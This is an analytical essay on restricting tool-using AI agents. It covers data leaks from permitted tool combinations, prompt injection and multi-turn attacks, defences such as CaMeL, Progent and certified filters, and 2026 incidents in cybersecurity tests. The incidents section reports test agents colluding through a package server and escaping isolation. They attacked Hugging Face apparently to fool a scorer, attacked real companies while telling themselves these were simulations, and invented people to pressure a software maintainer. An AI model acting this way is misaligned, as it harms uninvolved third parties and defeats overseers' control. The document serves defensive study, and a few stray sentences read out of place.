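An assistant that is allowed to read its owner's private files and send messages can leak the files' contents using only permitted actions. Each permission looks acceptable by itself, because reading a file doesn't send it anywhere and a message can't reveal the contents of files the assistant hasn't read.

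| Two permitted steps | Can a private file leak? |
|---|---|
| Read, read | No |
| Send, send | No |
| Send, read | No |
| Read, send | Yes |

The robot in the corridor fell down the stairs in the same way. Longer tasks make the problem worse. A leak is impossible only if the assistant sends all its messages before it reads anything. Of the 2ⁿ sequences of n steps, each a send or a read, n + 1 meet this condition, because the first read can come at any of n places or not at all. The other 2ⁿ − (n + 1) allow a leak, which is 26 of the 32 sequences of five steps and 1,013 of the 1,024 sequences of ten.

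Most of those sequences would be harmless, such as reading a price list and sending a price to a customer. Whether a sequence does harm depends on what is sent and to whom, which the tool names don't show. Forbidding every message after a read would block the harmful sequences, but the assistant could then no longer answer customers' questions from the files, which is probably why the owner granted both permissions. A sandbox doesn't block them either. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that an agent that sends out a customer database through a permitted connection stays within its sandbox.

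Combining information from several tools can also reveal something that no single tool provides. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, and the calendar shows a lunch. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. Although nobody has attacked the system or asked it to draw any conclusion about a job search, the assistant combines these details and sends the employee's manager a report that mentions a possible one.

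Qiao and colleagues define such a case as one where the conclusion is sensitive and no single tool result is enough to support it, but two or more results together are. They built 1,000 artificial tasks that met these conditions. In each task, the model could choose among six tools with prerecorded results. Two to five of these results were essential, and each essential result contained both information the task required and a fragment of the secret. Removing one of the tools that supplied them would therefore have prevented the leak, but it would also have prevented the model from completing the task.

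In tests by Qiao and colleagues, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The leakage rate rose from 78.7% when two tool results were essential to 93.4% when five were. The models could do the work without leaking. In one background check, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same tools, received the same results and both finished the job, but only Qwen3-32B disclosed the person's court history. Privacy instructions helped only a little. With reasoning switched off, the rate stayed above 86% under all three wordings tested, and with reasoning switched on, the best wording lowered it to 69.8%.

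Qiao and colleagues designed every task to contain a secret, so these rates don't measure how often assistants leak in ordinary use. They also counted any final answer that disclosed the conclusion as a leak, although an answer that only the owner reads does much less damage than a report to a manager. The experiment does show that checking each result separately can miss the problem completely.

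Security engineers usually limit damage through "least privilege", the rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this rule must cover not only each tool but also whole workflows and the information an agent derives from them. The paper adds that a more capable agent derives more facts from the same sources. Containment therefore depends partly on the agent's skill, although the containment argument was supposed to hold however skilled the system became.

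### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

An assistant that is allowed to read data and send messages might never leak anything on its own, but prompt injection lets an outsider influence what it does. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of web pages, documents and tool results as text, and it may obey an instruction in a document as if its owner had given it. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, the outsider writes part of the history that the agent's policy uses to choose actions.

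An injected instruction can redirect an assistant towards a different goal, whereas the moves that an opponent adds to AlphaZero's game history cannot make it play for a loss. The instruction adds nothing to the list of tools, so the output guarantee still holds. But it makes the harmful sequences more likely, because somebody who wants the leak is now helping to choose the steps.

This is why the safe combinations condition covers every sequence, not only the likely ones. If this condition and the other four hold, an injected instruction can't lead to an unacceptable state, however persuasive it is. If the safe combinations condition fails, the designer is relying on the model to recognise and refuse the instruction.

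*SafeClawBench* (2026) tested models on 600 adversarial tasks that included injected instructions and false entries in an agent's memory. Judged by their replies, models without extra protective instructions went along with the attack in 9.0% to 44.2% of tasks, depending on the model. A separate test let the agents use tools in a sandbox and looked for actual harm. It found harm in 347 of 12,000 matched cases (about 3%), and the check on replies had missed 291 of those 347 (84%).

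Stein explains that general-purpose tools increase the danger because an agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter hostile instructions, and an agent with more tools has more ways to carry them out.

### Harm spread over several requests

Sometimes the attacker is the person giving the instructions. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 365 harmful tasks that involved files, databases, websites, an online workspace or a command line, and had a language model rewrite each one as a series of requests, about three on average, with the same harmful aim. Six models carried out more of the tasks in this form. The increase averaged 16 percentage points and ranged from 8.8 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

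Only about 30% of the rewritten tasks split the harmful request into parts that look innocent. The rest keep it whole and disguise it, for example by giving it a harmless name. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks succeeded more often when Li and colleagues only inserted unrelated tasks between the steps. The 16 points therefore reflect disguise and longer conversations as well as dangerous combinations.

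Safeguards that take the whole history into account provide stronger evidence that the sequence matters. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, trained a component that compresses the conversation so far into an internal summary and feeds it to the model before each action. With three small models, this cut the success rate of attacks to below 8%, compared with around 20% to 34% for the strongest competing safeguard. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Li and colleagues' tasks. Fixed guidance about each tool lowered the average success rate of attacks from 84% to 55%, while a monitor that followed the whole sequence lowered it to 25% but made the agent somewhat less useful on ordinary tasks.

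A permission on a list depends only on the action, but a rule against sending private data must also depend on what the agent has already read. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review of 24 sources, describes proposals for such rules, which take account of the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. A rule of this kind can be exact if the harness keeps a reliable record of what the agent has read. The trained safeguards are easier to apply to vague dangers, but an attack success rate below 8% still means that some attacks work.

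### What a tool list still rules out

A tool list still rules out many actions. If the list is closed and the harness executes it faithfully, the assistant can directly cause only what some sequence of the listed calls can cause. An assistant that can only read a calendar and look up the weather can't delete a file or transfer money, even if its model is inclined to or a calendar entry contains hidden instructions to do so. Stein makes the same point about misaligned agents, arguing that the tools determine whether a model's tendency to misbehave turns into a harmful action.

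A designer can often prove such a limit without examining any sequences of calls. For example, if every listed call leaves the owner's files unchanged, from every state and for every possible argument, then the files are unchanged after any number of calls. The proof that legal moves lead only to chess positions has the same form. The proof about the files depends on what the tools can alter, so it holds whichever of the 10²³⁵ possible texts the assistant writes.

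"No outsider knows what is in the private files" is a different kind of property, because sending a message preserves it at the start but may not once the assistant has read one of those files.

For an assistant that can read files, read a calendar and send messages to anyone, the list gives these answers:

| Outcome | Can the listed calls cause it? |
|---|---|
| A file disappears | No, because no tool changes files |
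| Money leaves the owner's account | Not directly, but someone who receives a message might send it |
| A stranger receives a private file | Yes, by reading and then sending |
| A colleague receives false information | Yes, with a single message |

A tool list that includes no way to make payments stops the assistant from making one itself. Whether it also prevents payments that result from what the assistant does depends on the contained use condition. If the assistant can write to the company's bookkeeper, for example, a convincing message may lead the bookkeeper to make a transfer that no tool on the list could make.

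Narrow tools make more of these proofs possible. An assistant that could send messages only to its owner, for instance, could read every file but could not pass one directly to a stranger. A single tool that runs any command or operates the whole screen makes most of these proofs impossible, and then only the sandbox or the account's permissions limit what the assistant can do. Tools of this kind account for most of the recent growth in Stein's data.

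## Attempts to give agents a fixed list of actions again

As general-purpose tools have spread, some researchers have put narrower lists of actions back between the model and its tools. Most of their designs are meant to stop prompt injection. These designs assume that a model may obey any hostile instruction it reads, so the guarantee has to come from the software around the model.

### Fixed choices and fixed plans

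In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose agents that are deliberately restricted to particular tasks. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

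The strictest design in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" is the action-selector pattern. The model translates a request into one of a few ready-made actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot, for example, might be able to send a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point them to the payment settings. Hidden instructions in the order page can't affect the model, because it never reads the page. A hostile customer can at worst make it pick the wrong one of these three harmless actions. But the chatbot can't help with requests its developers didn't anticipate.

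The plan-then-execute pattern allows more. The model writes a complete list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and nothing it reads afterwards can change the list. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to John Doe, the plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails him. A calendar entry with hidden instructions can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. An assistant with ten tools has 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and a fixed plan leaves only one of them. The plan also fixes any arguments it spells out, but not arguments that come from the data.

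This pattern suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. A database agent that follows it can write a query and draw a chart of the results, but it can't check whether they answer the question.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for an assistant that finds and sorts the files on a computer. They compare the designs by reasoning about each one, not by measuring success rates.

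| Design | What the assistant can do | What hidden instructions in a file can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Full command line | In principle, all the tasks | Any command the assistant can run |
| User confirms each command | The same, with many interruptions | Harm through a command that looks innocent |
| Ready-made commands only | What the developers wrote, with little judgement about contents | Nothing |
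| Fixed plan | Tasks whose commands don't depend on earlier results | Misuse of the planned commands |
| A separate model for each file, limited to set answers | Tasks that split into separate judgements | Wrong treatment of that one file |

Even if a fixed plan contains only a search command and a move command, hidden instructions could make the assistant search for private files and move them to a public drive. The last design prevents this by having each model return only a yes or no, or one of a few categories, so instructions hidden in a file can do little more than send that file to the wrong folder.

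### Tracking where data comes from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to protect the arguments as well as the order of the calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
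3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns a value of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and then allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The program reads the channel, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the message. Someone who posts hidden instructions in the channel can't add a step to the program. They may get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's, but the tag shows that the address came from an untrusted source, and a policy can forbid messages to such addresses.

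The same policy also blocks the message when nobody is attacking, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel and has the same tag. A tag records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The designer can either require the user to confirm the address, which means the assistant can't finish the task alone, or trust the channel and give up the protection.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL can also stop leaks through connections that a sandbox permits, such as outgoing email, because its policies check where a message's contents came from.

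CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, which may be late in a long task. Suppose a company's security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the interpreter detects the problem only when it reaches the disconnection, after running all the earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before any tool runs. Their extension translates the program into a finite set of states and gives it to a model checker, which examines every path through them. The model checker can test rules about whole sequences, such as "no disconnection before approval" or "every ticket that opens is eventually closed". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can write a new plan.

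This checks the safe combinations condition mechanically, and it depends on the plan language being small. To keep the number of states finite, the extension assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even restricted Python keeps features that make such analysis difficult, including variables that can change type and errors that change which code runs next.

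### Rules over tool names and arguments

A fixed plan can't handle a task whose steps are in a document the agent hasn't read yet. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The system it describes, also called Progent, lets the list of permitted actions change during the task but controls how it grows. Developers can add Progent to an agent without redesigning it. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires a redesign and makes agents less useful.

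A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only to a certain person, and another might forbid payments above a certain amount. Software outside the model checks every call against these rules. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers.

In the example, a language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy that allows only a search for the email. The to-do list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's own Slack account. The agent now needs permission to read emails, look up the account and send a Slack message. Once it has looked up the account, a further update restricts Slack messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which may lead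 the model that writes the policies to propose a rule allowing this.

Progent handles these updates differently. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A solver for logical formulas checks this exactly, by looking for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. The restriction to the user's own account passes. The permissions for the to-do list and for the stranger both fail, so both need approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It partly restores the closed list condition, because the list can shrink during a task but can't grow unless someone approves.

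Progent reduced the share of successful attacks against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. The agent still did its ordinary tasks about as well as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

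The main tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these results don't measure monotonic confinement. The protection came from the language model's skill at writing narrow policies. Shi and colleagues also tried other settings on AgentDojo. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed fewer tasks than with automatic approval. Rejecting every expansion was the safest of the automatic settings. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this reviewer had few decisions to make.

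Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a hotel description that persuades an agent to book that hotel instead of a better one. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't yet work for agents that operate a screen, because the coordinates of a click don't show what it will do.

### A certified bound on the chance of harm

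CaMeL's policies and Progent's rules permit or block calls, but they don't give the probability that a whole task ends in harm. Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate an upper bound on that probability in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They return to the idea of a reachable set and add probabilities to it.

Their method starts with a finite catalogue of types of tool call. One of these, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. Engineers then choose a few yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Each combination of answers is a state, and some states count as harmful. A filter lists the calls that the agent may make in each state. The method rests on four assumptions:

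1. Given the current state and the next call, nothing else in the agent's history affects what happens next.
2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that enters a harmful state stays there.
3. Halting is always possible and safe.
4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

The engineers must also know every state that a call could lead to, though they don't need to know how likely each one is. If they leave out a state, the guarantee fails.

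Let V(k, s) be the highest probability of harm that any agent behind the filter could cause from state s with k calls left. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. Otherwise

V(k, s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. At each step, the formula assumes that the agent picks the most dangerous call the filter allows. The bound therefore covers any model, including one that is trying to do harm.

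The robot in the five-cell corridor illustrates this. Suppose it starts in cell 3, makes two moves, and slips in the wrong direction one time in ten. Without a filter, the worst plan is "right, right", which ends on the stairs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the filter forbids "right" in cell 4, the robot can fall only if it reaches cell 4 and then slips while moving left, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

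In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and allow a margin of error. For each pair of a state and a call, the estimated probabilities may be wrong by a total of

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) × R/δ)),

where n is the number of recorded outcomes used for that pair, m is the number of states the call could lead to, R is the number of such pairs, and δ is the accepted chance that the margins are too small. The corridor has eight pairs of a cell and a move, each with two possible outcomes. With 3,200 records of each and δ = 0.05, β is 0.06, so the true chance of a slip may be 3 percentage points higher or lower than the estimate. The certificate uses whichever values make harm most likely.

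| Filter in cell 4 | Worst chance of a fall if the slip rate is known | Certified from logs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| "Right" forbidden | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Only HALT allowed | 0 | 0 |

If the logs contain too few records of a call, the method assumes the call leads to its worst possible outcome, so the logs don't need to contain any accidents. A program builds the filter by forbidding one call at a time until the bound falls below a chosen limit. A filter that allows only HALT always meets the limit, so the program searches for one that leaves the agent more to do.

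### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first used a 7 × 7 grid with a harmful block in the middle. On this grid, they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 recorded runs, they built a filter and certified that the risk was at most 7.2%. The true worst case was 0.9%. They then repeated the process with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit. But the first filter was so cautious that it forbade about half of all state-move pairs.

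The next test used a simulated file system, where the agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. Harm meant either giving itself write access before the confirmation and then altering production files, or deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did either. A simpler method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent did harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter stopped the adversarial agent by forbidding only 4.2% of the pairs.

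They then put language models behind the same filter. In 39 of the 150 runs for each agent, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Four of the seven agents had these results:

| Agent | Harmful runs, no filter | Harmful runs, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
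| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The filter made the 3-billion-parameter model much more useful. That model tended to give itself write access too early, and when the filter blocked the attempt, it went back and got the confirmation. The largest model did harm only when attacked, and the filter did not reduce the number of tasks it completed.

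None of the seven agents did harm in 1,050 filtered runs. But these are small models, and a more capable one might find effects that the engineers' list of facts leaves out. The list in this experiment, for instance, doesn't include whether the agent has read something private, so an agent that read a secret and sent it to a stranger would count as safe. The engineers could add that fact, but each added fact doubles the number of possible states, and 20 facts give more than a million.

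The first assumption is also hard to confirm. Baheri and Wei tested it by checking whether earlier states helped to predict what happened next. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, the test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could examine. They stress that such a test can only show that a set of facts is inadequate, never that it is adequate. Small errors also add up. If an agent's hidden history can shift the probabilities by half a percentage point at each call, ten calls add 5 percentage points to the bound, which equals the entire limit in the file-system experiment.

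### Whether training could replace the check

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that developers can't train a model to act safely and must check its actions from outside. They say a model can learn to recognise harmful text because the harm is in the text. But whether a command to delete user 7731 is harmful depends on whether the agent's user granted the authority to do it, and on whether the instruction came from the agent's user or from a document. In their view, the authority the user granted doesn't appear in what the model reads, so a model trained to refuse can learn only superficial signs of danger.

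In research they cite, a model trained to resist injection carried out disguised requests like this deletion 78% of the time, although the original model refused the deletion. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Models without this training weren't cautious enough either, and kept to least privilege throughout in fewer than 15% of requests, partly because tools with broad access often need fewer arguments and are easier to call.

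Li and Zhao want a separate checker to review the actions a model proposes and allow them, narrow them or refer them to a person. They also expect this to make agents more capable, because developers could drop the training that makes models refuse harmless work.

Their evidence shows that some safety training backfires, but Shi and colleagues' results count against the claim that training can't help. Without Progent, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, compared with 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. The two models differ in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. Progent's first policies also come from a language model that sees only the user's request and the available tools. These policies would be unlikely to work so well if the request contained no information about what the user had authorised.

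The argument for an outside check holds without the stronger claim. Training can make harmful calls rare, but a checker can block every payment to an unlisted account even when the model is completely fooled.

### Who writes the rules

A checker enforces mistaken rules as well as correct ones. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) used 14 tool calls to test hand-written rules for agents on a developer's own computer, and 13 got the intended response. The other was a request to delete a temporary folder, which should have gone to the user for approval. The software blocked it because a rule against deleting the whole disk matched any path that began with a slash. This mistake was only an inconvenience, but an equally loose pattern in a rule that allows deletions could have lost someone's files.

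*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend heavily on hand-written policies being correct and complete. Letting a model write the policies saves work, but then somebody has to judge its proposals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. It helps that Progent's policies are rarely expanded, but in its example the legitimate request and the attack both arrive through emails, and the solver can't help the reviewer tell them apart.

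Even correct rules don't ensure faithful execution. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify in detail how a checker should approve one exact action and prevent the approval from being used twice. They state that their specification doesn't establish that the user's intent was recorded correctly, that the approved action is carried out faithfully, or that every route to an effect passes through the checker. For example, when Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, calls to tools built into the agent bypass it.

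Some harms are also hard to state as rules about tools. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) observe in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that safeguards tend to be either broad but weakly enforced or strongly enforced but narrow. The same reply may comfort one person and distress another, and a rule that checks only a message's recipient can't distinguish the two cases.

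Users often want help they can't specify in advance. Someone who asks an assistant to "deal with my inbox while I'm away" may want it to decline invitations but not to cancel a contract, and may not have thought about either. A strict policy would stop the assistant at every unexpected email, and a loose one would let it cancel the contract. Li and Zhao list as an unsolved problem how to express authority for open-ended tasks.

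### Limits that make harm harder

A more optimistic view is that a limit can help without being absolute. Blocking the easier routes to a disaster raises the level of ability a system needs to cause it, and each further restriction can raise that level again. If the level ends up well above the ability of any system that people are likely to build soon, the restrictions prevent the disaster even though some route to it remains. A loophole refutes this argument only if it is about as easy to use as the routes that the restrictions closed.

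The argument is sound but limited, and it explains why an incomplete set of rules can be worth having. If an agent can read files but send messages only to its owner, it has to find a fault in its tools or persuade its owner before it can leak anything to a stranger, and both are harder than sending an email.

But a restriction raises Y only if it closes the easiest route that remains. Removing an assistant's Google Drive tool achieves almost nothing if its browser is still logged in to the same account. Several restrictions can also fail at once if they share a weakness, such as a fault in the software that reads tool calls.

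Attackers can also try many times. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, about the rate Shi and colleagues measured with Progent, the probability that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeated attacks can't make an action-selector agent with three harmless actions take a harmful one, provided its software works as intended.

How much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. A spending or time limit hardly affects an agent that books a train ticket, but it could stop one that manages a year-long research project. The margin between Y and a system's ability also shrinks when a developer installs a better model under the same rules. The developer then has to retest any limit that worked only because the old model couldn't find a way around it.

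## Agents with network access in 2026

An agent with a command line and an internet connection can do nearly anything a person could do from the same computer. Nobody lists its actions in advance. Engineers limit it by deciding which machines its computer can reach and which passwords and access keys it holds.

Between April and July 2026, agents in three sets of cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, each published an account. The tests measured how well models can attack computers, so the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

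If an agent does harm by breaking out of the action space it was granted, the isolation has failed. But an agent can also do harm without breaking out, if that space is wider than its designers believed. In that case the fault lies in the configuration, and every barrier may have worked.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents worked in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. They could install software from an internal package server, so they didn't need to contact public sources themselves.

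From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. It meant to keep them apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another on the package server. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest apparently ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

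Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests contain 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues infer a different motive. The agents had already worked out the answers but believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

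This inference draws on the agents' messages and the reasoning recorded in about 1,300 transcripts. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine. On either account, the attacking agents wanted a passing score and had no separate use for Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined because they expected it to help the group.

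The message board was inside the granted action space, because the server was not designed to keep its users apart and permission to install packages was enough to leave a message. OpenAI had excluded internet access from that space, but the agents got it by exploiting a previously unknown fault in the package server. The output guarantee held throughout, since the agents could only issue commands. Faithful execution failed because the server did something OpenAI did not expect.

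OpenAI had removed the direct route from the sandbox to the internet, but the sandbox could still contact the package server, which could contact the internet.

### Anthropic's open path

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

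In each of the six exercises, a Claude model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environment. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

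In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application.

This was a configuration failure. The network settings did not enforce the limit stated in the prompt, so the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get online.

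Press coverage blurred the difference between the cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models "broke out" of their testing environment, and described OpenAI's agents the same way. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security magazine SC Media, argues against merging the cases. It adds that OpenAI had a similar incident in an Irregular environment, and that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. An engineer can close a connection known to be open, but can't fix a fault in the same way until someone discovers it.

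Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This explains how the models got online, but only partly explains what they did there. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees possible progress in newer models but wants more tests before concluding that they have improved.

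### Internet access that AISI granted on purpose

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

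The agents acted inside the space that AISI had granted them, and nobody had told them to avoid the people they might find there. They did not break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew the connection was open, but it did not anticipate that an agent would use it against strangers. It misjudged the effects of actions it had permitted, and the safe combinations condition covers such effects.

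| Event | What the testers believed | What the setup allowed | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | Agents could not communicate | Leaving messages on the package server | Configuration |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | The package server was a controlled route | Access through an unknown fault | Isolation |
| Anthropic's six runs | There was no internet access | Open internet access | Configuration |
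| AISI's ten runs | Agents would use the internet for their task | Contact with anyone online | Configuration |

The difficulty of the challenge probably contributed to the unsanctioned actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. But AISI also saw such actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

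### How often agents did this

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The clean record of the five other models is weak evidence, because 44 runs are too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. The nine Mythos 5 runs are also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

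Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of how a model behaves once it has a connection, because it depends on how many of the environments were actually open to the internet. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open path, for example, the rate among those would be about one in 167.

For OpenAI, 700 agents out of "tens of thousands" is between 0.7% and 3.5%. That average does not show how strongly the agents affected one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this influence, just as checking each Oracle's message separately does not check the messages in pairs.

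These rates don't measure ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards, chosen tasks that call for attacks and, in OpenAI's case, given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt from its coding product could cut agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. Still, 1% of 700 agents is seven, and the attack on Hugging Face spread after a single agent found a way in and others copied it.

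Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected publicity stunts. This is unlikely in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

### What the testers changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also removed the package server from the environment where the agents had worked. Its new design runs high-risk code in virtual machines, which separate the code from the underlying computer, and puts two independent layers of network controls around them. Such code may no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a restricted service that supplies cached web content for particular tasks.

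It matters a great deal whether the layers are independent. If agents had a 1% chance of getting through each of two independent layers, their chance of getting through both would be 0.01%. If one faulty shared service, such as the package server, offered a way around both, the chance would be 1% again.

OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate in hindsight, after improving its methods for detecting exactly this behaviour.

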